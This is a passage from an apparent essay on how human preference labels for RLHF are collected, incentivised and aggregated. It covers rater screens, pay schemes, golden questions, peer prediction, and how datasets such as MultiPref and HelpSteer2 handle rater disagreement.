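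Developers can add information to help raters judge. *DxHF* (2025), one of the few controlled studies of a labeling screen for language models, tested a screen that breaks long responses into individual claims. The screen made people's feedback significantly more accurate, particularly when they were likely to be uncertain. A list of claims probably helps most when raters are judging accuracy. It may be less suitable for judging the warm and blunt replies to the business owner, because tone depends on how the sentences fit together.

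Help from an AI can shift raters' labels toward the AI's own answer. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people labeling sponsored posts on social media saw explanations and highlighted words from ChatGPT, but not its verdict. Their labels still moved toward its predictions by more than the share of sponsored posts would explain. The researchers could not tell whether this made the labels better or worse. If raters also followed the AI on posts it had got wrong, that would clearly distort the labels.

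Asking raters for a written reason can make them read more carefully and lets developers spot misunderstandings. Nvidia's raters explained every choice. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style, such as friendliness, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style. Wang and colleagues credit their guidance for keeping raters focused on substance. But raters who know a company wants substance have a reason not to write that they liked the friendly tone. The choice blindness experiment also showed that people's explanations can be poor evidence of why they made a choice.

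The reasons didn't improve training either. A reward model trained to write an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The researchers caution that more structured explanations might give a different result.

It also matters when raters are asked for reasons. The text-span project asks them to highlight passages they like or dislike and give reasons before choosing. This could make them choose more carefully, but it could also favor features that are easy to point to, such as an extra step in the sleep plan. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) instead showed people their earlier choices in a follow-up study, asked for reasons and let them change their minds. Developers who keep both the original and revised choices can see how asking for reasons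 changed them.

### Shaping choices to fit a formula

Most of these effects are unintended results of a design. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change people's choices to better match the formula used in training.

Their experiments use a driving game. A van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compare short clips of the van's route, and an algorithm estimates the point values from their choices, which requires an assumption about how people judge a clip.

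Researchers usually assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people compare clips by partial return, the total points earned during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people compare them by regret instead, which is the best final score available at the start of a clip minus the best final score still available at its end.

Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best possible final score is 50 − 5 = 45. Suppose also that each clip lasts three moves and the van can collect each coin only once. In clip A the van drives the wrong way and picks up two coins. In clip B it drives straight toward the destination.

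| | Clip A: coins, wrong way | Clip B: right way |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best final score still available | −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return and clip B the lower regret. Under the logistic formula used in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in partial return gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A, while the difference in regret gives a 98% chance that she prefers B. If she picks B because it shows better driving, an algorithm that assumes she chose by partial return will treat her choice as evidence that coins are worth less than they are.

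Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing choices closer to one formula or the other:

- **Showing the quantities.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practiced choosing by it and received corrections. The question then asked which path had the higher value.
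- **Changing only the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

All participants first learned the game's point values, so the researchers could check whether the choices fit the intended formula better than a control group's did. They could also check whether an algorithm using that formula learned to drive well from those choices.

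| Method | Intended formula | Participants (changed / control) | Did choices move toward it? | Did the algorithm learn better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the quantities | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
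| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not reliably | Yes |

Showing people the quantities worked, but developers can't do this in practice because they would need to know the values they are trying to learn. Training people is feasible but tiring. When participants trained on the van had to judge a spaceship game with different point values, those who had learned regret found it harder to focus and rated their own calculations lower than those who had learned partial return. The control group's choices were already close to regret, which left little room for improvement.

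Changing the question takes the least effort of these methods, but its effects are the least predictable. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to move their choices toward a third formula that also accounts for the luck of the outcome. The shift toward that formula was not statistically reliable, but the choices moved significantly toward regret.

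The experiments were small, and the researchers excluded many participants for failing checks of attention and understanding (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment). In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group and one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

Driving games also differ from chatbot training, which mostly uses judgments of single responses, where these formulas are largely equivalent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks, where a person judges a series of steps. For example, someone reviewing an AI agent's work halfway through a task could judge either what it has finished or how well it has prepared for the rest.

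### When shaping answers is legitimate

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as a way to improve data. They distinguish what a person wants from how she turns it into a choice, and say they aim to change only the second. This is like asking someone to record a room's temperature in Celsius because the form requires it. The request changes the number she writes down without changing how warm the room is, and it keeps readers of the form from misinterpreting her answer.

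The argument works well in the driving game because the researchers had told everyone what coins and moves were worth, so they could compare what the algorithm learned with those values. A rater reading two replies to the owner of a failing business has no such list of points. If she hasn't decided how much kindness matters compared with honesty, training partly supplies her preference rather than just helping her express it. As with written instructions, that is acceptable if she is extending a company's policy, but not if her label is supposed to be evidence of what people want.

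After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People had followed both rules, so their choices alone would not have shown that many had reservations about partial return. If raters follow a rule that they often disagree with, a company shouldn't present the labels as the raters' own preferences.

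Developers can sometimes ask more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different formulas, because each can capture something true. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. A rater can express both judgments if the screen asks about each and developers store the answers separately.

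## Recruiting, paying and checking raters

A rater's answer can also depend on how the company hires, pays and supervises her. These decisions affect who stays in the job and how much thought they give each pair, so two companies with identical questions and screens can still collect different labels.

### Admission and removal

InstructGPT's screening test scored applicants partly on how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Suppose 100 people apply for a similar job, and 60 of them think a chatbot should quote a slur in a rap song while 40 would prefer asterisks. The test includes a case like this, with "quote it" as the official answer. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second pass, the company hires 54 people who favor quoting and 12 who don't. Support for quoting is then 82% among the raters, compared with 60% among the applicants, although nobody has changed their mind.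 That suits a company that wants raters to extend its own policy, but the 82% doesn't measure public opinion.

Removing raters who often disagree with their colleagues has the same effect more gradually, because it removes careful raters with unusual views as well as careless ones.

A company can instead remove raters whose own answers are inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with RLHF data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent raters had erred equally in both directions, removing them should have changed the averages much less. These changes don't establish that the filtered labels are closer to what people think, since someone torn between two values may also give inconsistent answers.

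### Pay and time

Paying by the task rewards speed. At $2.50 per comparison, a rater who spends 10 minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, while one who spends four minutes earns $37.50. This gives raters a reason to judge by what they can see at a glance, such as length or headings, and to skip slow work like opening links. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but careless work earns as much as careful work, so employers tend to add time limits or track output. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues visited two Indian labeling centers in 2022 and found that managers tried to measure everything, including quality, by counting (*Making Data Work Count*, 2023).

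*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a campaign report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, gives some recent figures on conditions in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union that includes workers for Google's parent company, and the report argues for data workers' right to organize and bargain. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers, a broader category than preference raters that includes people who rate search results, and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time.

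More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their jobs. A rater who doesn't know how her employer will judge her work has to guess what it wants, and the safest guess may be whatever she thinks other raters will say. Workers with grievances had more reason to answer a union's survey, so the percentages may be too high for the workforce as a whole. The survey also didn't measure how more time would change the labels.

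Companies have also started hiring expensive specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. The article calls even this work precarious. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

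Many of these specialists write detailed criteria for grading answers instead of picking the better of two answers. A lawyer can spot an invented court case that most raters would miss, so hiring lawyers should improve labels that depend on legal facts. But lawyers and bankers are a poor sample of the public when the question is whether a joke is offensive or a reply is too blunt.

### A bonus for matching the majority

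A company that can't check its raters' answers may be tempted to pay them for agreeing with one another. Suppose it adds 10 cents whenever a rater's label matches the majority of three other raters. One rater prefers response A, the single sentence about sleep, but expects 70% of the others to pick B, the longer plan. The chance that at least two of three pick B is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

so reporting B earns her 7.8 cents on average, and reporting A earns her 2.2 cents. She can more than triple her expected bonus by reporting the response she thinks is worse.

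If 30% of raters privately prefer A and all raters reason this way, every label will favor B. The chance that two raters agree rises from 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) to 100%. Anyone who measures quality by agreement will think the data have improved, but the labels no longer show that 30% of raters preferred A. A reward model fitted to honest labels would have reproduced the 70–30 split. Training on the unanimous labels instead keeps pushing the two scores further apart, as it would if response A contained an arithmetic error.

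The raters' expectations about each other may also be mistaken. If most of them privately prefer the single sentence but each assumes that the others like long answers, they will still choose the plan and all collect the bonus. Agreement bonuses do less damage when raters can find the answer independently, as with a sum, because working it out is usually the best way to match the other raters.

### Paying for honest reports

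Peer prediction schemes also base a rater's pay on a comparison with other people's answers, but they aim to make honest answers the most profitable. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed one for comparisons like those in RLHF. Each rater judges a single pair. In outline, a rater who picks A over B gets a bonus if a second rater picks A over a third response, C, and pays an equal penalty if another rater picks B over C.

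The penalty removes the reward for agreeing without judging the responses. If all the raters choose at random or always click on the left, the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

Suppose a rater likes A better and doesn't know what other people think. Her own reaction is some evidence about theirs, so she might give A a 60% chance of beating C and B only a 50% chance. With a bonus and a penalty of $1, picking A earns her 60 − 50 = 10 cents on average, and picking B costs her 10 cents.

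Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this kind of scheme, meaning that a rater does best by being honest if everyone else is. Raters also earn more in this equilibrium than in any other in which they all follow the same strategy. The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people tend to prefer response A to response B, they choose A over any third response at least as often as they choose B over it.

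This doesn't give the rater in the sleep example a reason to report honestly. She already expects most people to prefer the plan, so by the same assumption she should expect the plan to do at least as well as the sentence against C, and reporting the plan still pays. Peer prediction rewards honesty when a rater's own opinion is her best clue to what others think, but not when she knows she is in the minority. Raters can also exploit it by all picking the longer response. Length then predicts the other raters' choices very well, so they can all make money without reading the responses.

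Many versions of peer prediction also need a shared prior, meaning that all participants start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It offers a proof that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace this assumption. A company that has screened its raters for agreement may have trouble meeting that condition.

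### Golden questions

Golden questions are test items with known answers, which a company mixes into raters' ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of these questions as a contract problem. The company wants careful labels but can't see how hard a rater is working, so it offers base pay plus a bonus for passing the test. The rater then decides how much effort the bonus is worth.

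In one version of their model, effort is the probability, θ, that the rater really judges a pair. Otherwise she picks at random. On a question that every attentive rater gets right, her chance of a correct answer is

θ + (1 − θ)/2

If a rater pays attention to 80% of two-choice test questions and guesses on the rest, she gets about 90% right. If the pass mark is 80%, she could let her attention fall toward 60% and still hope to pass. She needs a much larger safety margin with 10 test questions than with 100, because luck affects her score more on a short test.

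Because raters adjust in this way, adding test questions helps less than it would if their effort were fixed. With effort fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing a rater by accident would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. Liu and colleagues show that when the rater chooses her effort strategically, and the company sets the contract to get the effort it wants, the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n). Suppose a test of 25 questions wrongly fails 10% of raters whose effort is above the pass mark. Using 100 questions would cut that to about 0.01% if effort were fixed, but only to about 4% if raters adjust. Paying in proportion to the test score, with no pass mark, closes the gap to the ideal contract faster as n grows, but doesn't hold raters to any minimum effort.

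The theory implies that a good test question has a certain answer and looks like an ordinary question. If the answer is uncertain, the company can't tell whether a rater thought about it or guessed, and if raters can recognize the test, they can make an effort only on test questions. To find questions, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to pick the pairs on which it is most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choices matched more than 90% of the existing labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They suggest that human experts then review the selection. That review matters because the reward model learned from earlier labels. If earlier raters were biased toward long answers, the test could reward new raters for the same bias.

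Liu and colleagues tried the method on 90 people recruited online. Each person picked the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the test questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how often answers to the remaining seven questions matched the existing labels.

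| Test questions | People who passed | People who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts, though a four-point difference between such small groups could be partly luck. Some of the difference may also have a simpler explanation, because one of the added lines told raters to select a response that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online, when their task was to pick the safer response. A rater who overlooked that line and did the task properly would have failed the check. Since every rater could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show that offering one makes people work harder.

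The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, because Liu and colleagues had chosen pairs on which a reward model agreed strongly with the existing label. The results are therefore weak evidence about comparisons on which people reasonably differ. Passing a test about obvious dangers shows that a rater was paying attention, but it is no evidence that she is right to prefer the blunt reply given to the owner of the failing business. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a "correct" answer is very hard to define for controversial questions. A company that tests raters on such questions is checking whether they share its opinion.

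Other checks don't need an official answer for each question, but they have different weaknesses. An earlier paper from the same group, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), develops a check of whether raters are consistent with themselves, but a rater who always picks the longer response would easily pass it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting labels from a product's ordinary users by showing them answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. Users who tend to prefer the better model's answers count as more reliable, so someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's plainer style would count as less reliable.

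### People who know they are training an AI

Even attentive, honest people may choose differently because they know an AI will learn from their choices. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

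In the first experiment, participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of this. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer ($3 or less) could cost at most 15 cents.

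The people training the AI rejected unfair offers more often than the control group did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The trainers could have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later, when the bonus would rise to 15%.

The second experiment separated these motives. One group of 127 expected to meet the AI they trained, another group of 107 knew that only other people would meet it, and 101 people served as controls. Both training groups rejected unfair offers more often than the controls did, and they did not differ reliably from each other. People gave up a little money to make an AI treat strangers fairly. They also rejected somewhat more of the fair offers this time, mostly $4 ones.

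Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments in which people changed their behavior when told that their choices would train an AI. When the researchers invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up the changed behavior.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that choices made during training match people's ordinary preferences. How far this applies to raters is uncertain. The game has real money at stake and a strong norm of fairness, while a rater comparing two sleep tips may not particularly want to improve the AI's character. RLHF also asks raters directly about the AI's behavior, so a rater who picks the response she thinks an AI ought to give may be doing what the company wants. Developers would misread her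 label if they took it to show which answer she would like to receive herself. For instance, she might reward a chatbot for refusing to write a fake doctor's note but still want it to write one for her when she needs a day off.

### Can stress change what raters prefer?

Much AI training work is unpleasant as well as rushed, and some raters read about violence, abuse and suicide. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained distress leads raters to favor responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. Raters with the same employer may read similar material under similar pressure, so their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift.

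Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use made-up numbers to show how large the effect could be. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to pick the validating response, that response's overall share rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%.

The hypothesis comes with five predictions, and nobody has tested it yet:

- Raters' preference for validating responses grows as they spend more time with distressing material.
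- Affected models are unusually validating when users are distressed or lonely, but not when they ask neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models give more validation relative to advice when users are distressed.
- They refuse less often in borderline cases, such as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and checking it would require records that companies keep private. The others concern finished models, which could show the same patterns simply because their developers wanted a warm chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that distress has changed preference labels. Most of what is known about psychological strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

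The planned pilot study would compare three stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts to see whether the study's measures of validation and advice are reliable. It can't connect the model's behavior to the state of any human rater, because GPT-4o produced the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's training.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign raters to read distressing or neutral material and then have both groups judge the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a similar study, and note that it would need ethical review because it could harm people who have already been through trauma. If the distressed group chose validating responses no more often than the other group, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for short-term distress.

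## Interpreting disagreement between raters

InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Readers can't tell from this figure why the raters disagreed, or whether their disagreement was spread evenly across the comparisons or concentrated in some of them.

Suppose every pair of responses has a favorite that 84% of raters would choose. Two raters agree if both pick the favorite or both pick the other response, so their agreement rate is

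0.84² + 0.16² = 73%

Now suppose instead that all raters make the same choice on 46% of pairs, and that the other 54% are coin flips. The agreement rate is then

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%

In the first case, developers can train on the majority's choice for every pair and usually match what most raters favor. In the second, the majority's choice is meaningless for more than half the data.

Adding a third rater doesn't help distinguish a dataset where every pair has a response that 84% of raters prefer from one where raters are evenly divided on more than half the pairs and always agree on the rest. In both cases, three raters would all agree on about 60% of pairs. Four raters would split two against two on about 11% of pairs in the first case and about 20% in the second.

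Even with 100 raters per pair, developers would know the size of each split but not its cause. An 84–16 split could mean that every rater makes a mistake 16% of the time, or that 16% of raters consistently want something different. Developers can start to tell these explanations apart by checking whether the same people dissent each time. To do that, they need to know which labels came from the same person, so *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023) recommends storing an anonymous rater ID with every label.

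### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake, because the user's request was unclear, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things. Each cause calls for a different response from developers.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A rater doesn't notice that one response cites an invented court case | Correct the label, or collect more labels so that careful raters outvote it |
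| Unclear request | A user asks for "a short guide to Java", which could mean the island or the programming language | Find out what the user meant, or train the model to ask |
| Different readings of the question | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean comforting | Rewrite the question |
| Different values | Raters agree that one reply is kinder and the other more honest, but not on which matters more | Decide whose view counts, or give different users different answers |

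A company that treats different values as mistakes may dismiss good raters. If it instead treats mistakes as different values, it may train a model as though a preference for answers with invented court cases were a matter of taste. Raters with no view can make disagreement harder to interpret, since their guesses also produce an even split.

### One word, several measurements

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "helpful" can fail this condition, because one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

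Suppose 100 raters compare a warm reply and a blunt reply to the owner of a failing business and choose the more helpful one. Sixty take "helpful" to mean supportive and pick the warm reply, while 40 take it to mean actionable and pick the blunt one. The result is a 60–40 split. But all 100 might agree that the warm reply is more comforting and the blunt one contains more usable advice, in which case asking about each quality separately would have produced unanimous answers.

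Asking the same rater again doesn't reveal that she interprets a criterion differently than the company intended. If she always reads "helpful" as "informative", she will sincerely give the same answer each time. But if the company wanted to know which reply the user could act on, her answers consistently measure the wrong thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other checks, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question and using differential item functioning analysis to find questions that work differently in different groups. For example, a researcher could test whether older and younger raters who gave the replies identical scores for information, comfort and practical use still differ on which reply is more "helpful".

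It isn't always easy to tell whether raters disagree because they interpret a word differently or because they hold different values. A rater may take "helpful" to mean comforting because she thinks a frightened person needs comfort. If the disagreement disappears when raters are shown a definition, it was probably about the word, but raters may also have set aside their own values to follow the definition.

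Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback. They call words like "helpful" and "harmless" empty signifiers, a term from social theory for words that people view positively but interpret differently. They argue that nobody objects to these goals because they haven't been defined precisely. Detailed guidelines don't always solve this, since several projects that used them still reported low agreement. Kirk and colleagues also note that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in Anthropic's 2022 data. If those people shared an unusual reading of "helpful", it would have dominated the dataset.

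### What divided raters in two datasets

Most public preference datasets contain one label per pair, either because one person judged it or because the developers combined several answers before release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual answers behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which had about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response separately.

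The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters favored different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this standard, raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Nvidia's main release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the raters appear to agree more than they did.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

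| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software). One response described how robust and scalable it was, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are reasonable ways to follow the instruction.

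Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not errors. In the samples, errors seem to play a part in only a minority of divided pairs. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and when three of them sorted the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected kappa of just under 0.6). The category "length," for example, describes how the responses differed, which is only a clue to why the raters disagreed. Raters could disagree over a 300-word difference because they have different tastes, understand "better" differently, or didn't all read to the end.

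### How reward models score divided pairs

If raters split evenly on a pair, a reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every rater's label, and tested them on at least 500 other pairs. The table shows the average probability that the models assigned to the response they scored higher.

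| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The reward models were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every label made the models less confident overall but hardly helped them distinguish the two kinds of pair. Each pair had only a few labels, so the models had to generalize from similar pairs, and the features that lead raters to disagree may be hard to learn that way.

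Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, so that a response people disagree about can have a wider range. Given one pair that divided raters and one on which they agreed, the best of these models picked out the divided pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance. Developers who relied on the new models to find divided pairs would still miss many.

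### The case for keeping every label

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve differences between raters. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak and a strong version. Suppose ten raters judge the sleep advice and seven choose the longer plan. A weak perspectivist collects all ten opinions but reduces them to one label, "plan". A strong perspectivist keeps seven labels for the plan and three for the single sentence throughout training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to include the pair in the training data ten times, once with each rater's label.

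The idea appears in earlier work. *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, challenged the belief in a single correct label. Barbara Plank and her coauthors used measures of disagreement between raters to train programs that identify parts of speech.

Basile and colleagues extend the argument to subjects that people usually consider objective. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for doctors grading slides of ovarian cancer, and point out that a majority can be wrong when the experts are in the minority. Keeping all the doctors' labels records their uncertainty. It doesn't imply that a tumor has several correct grades, whereas two people can both be right about which sleep advice they prefer. Basile and colleagues accept that the best approach depends on the subject, and that keeping several labels can sometimes make a ground truth less reliable.

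Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a more political argument in *The Consensus Trap*. They conclude that majority voting silences minorities and that agreement statistics encourage this, because a project can raise its agreement rate by removing people who dissent. They reviewed 346 papers in which labeling was a substantial topic, selected from 30,897 at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. One paper in the review found that changing the makeup of a "jury" of raters altered 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic.

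The review interprets papers from leading English-language conferences and doesn't estimate how often majority voting causes harm. Some of its findings also fit poorly with its description of disagreement as a "high-fidelity signal". It reports that workers who fear losing their pay hide their own views and guess what the client wants, and that workers who see a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it. Labels produced this way don't represent the workers' perspectives, even if a dataset keeps every label. The review also describes hate speech labeling in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71% and discussion among local experts could resolve it. Some of those raters probably lacked context, so their first answers were not perspectives that needed to be preserved.

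### The case for a single answer

A chatbot has to send one reply even when raters disagree about what it should say. If raters split 60–40 on whether to quote a slur in full or replace it with asterisks, the chatbot still has to do one or the other, and the split doesn't settle which it should do.

Some disagreement also comes from rater error. If three of ten raters miss an invented court case, a developer who keeps their labels treats their mistake as a minority preference. Perspectivists can reply that a majority vote gives the wrong result when seven raters miss the invention and three catch it. But that objection supports giving more weight to raters who check rather than preserving both answers.

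Safety rules must also be applied consistently. Suppose 10% of raters would allow a chatbot to answer a dangerous request, and the chatbot therefore answered it 10% of the time. Someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Developers who need a single answer can use a rule other than majority vote. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy under which the model refuses a request if any user thinks it should. The model would then refuse even if only three of ten raters objected. A developer can apply such a rule only if the dataset still contains those three objections. Keeping every label is therefore compatible with choosing one rule for the model's behavior.

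Automated testing can penalize a company for making its model deliberately cautious. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of responses where human raters were divided and one response complied with the request while the other refused. They found that an AI judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A cautious model would therefore lose most of these comparisons, even though the human raters had not agreed that it was wrong.

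### An experiment on combining ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way developers handle disagreement between raters changes what a model learns. For the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies that a small chatbot without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all.

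People who rated the same reply gave different scores in about 85% of cases. This figure overstates their disagreement, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different scores. The rate was highest for helpfulness, at 86%, even though the survey defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance.

Some groups also differed on average. The paper's statement that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did refers to odds. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The odds that Black participants rated a reply as more emotionally aware were 44% higher than for White participants, which would raise a 50% probability to 59%. The detailed results in Ali and colleagues' extended version show no statistically reliable difference between Americans and Germans on any of the five scales.

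Raters within the same group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rater's sex, politics or ethnicity is therefore a poor predictor of their individual ratings.

The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using five methods of combining the ratings. A more negative number in the table means a larger reduction in toxicity.

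| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Use only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging, which like majority voting leaves one label per reply, did about as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for preserving each person's view. Replies had about three raters each, so some had no majority, as when people gave scores of 1, 3 and 5. Requiring full agreement would have excluded about 85% of the replies, so the poor result of that method may largely reflect a shortage of data.

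The choice of raters affected toxicity less than the method of handling their disagreements. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, while models trained on every rating and those trained on majority votes differed by 0.084.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' toxicity, after checking that it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. The experiment therefore shows which method reduced toxicity most by GPT-4o-mini's scores, but not which model would best serve people who disagree about what is toxic.

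The study found that five-point ratings worked better than coarser ones, but the researchers created the coarser ratings by merging the five-point answers, and left out neutral answers for the two-point version. The result shows how much information merging loses, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

### When every group shares the same artifact

Keeping every label avoids having to combine them, but the labels can still contain artifacts, which are effects of the collection method that look like facts about the raters or the responses. Even a diverse group of raters can all be subject to the same artifact.

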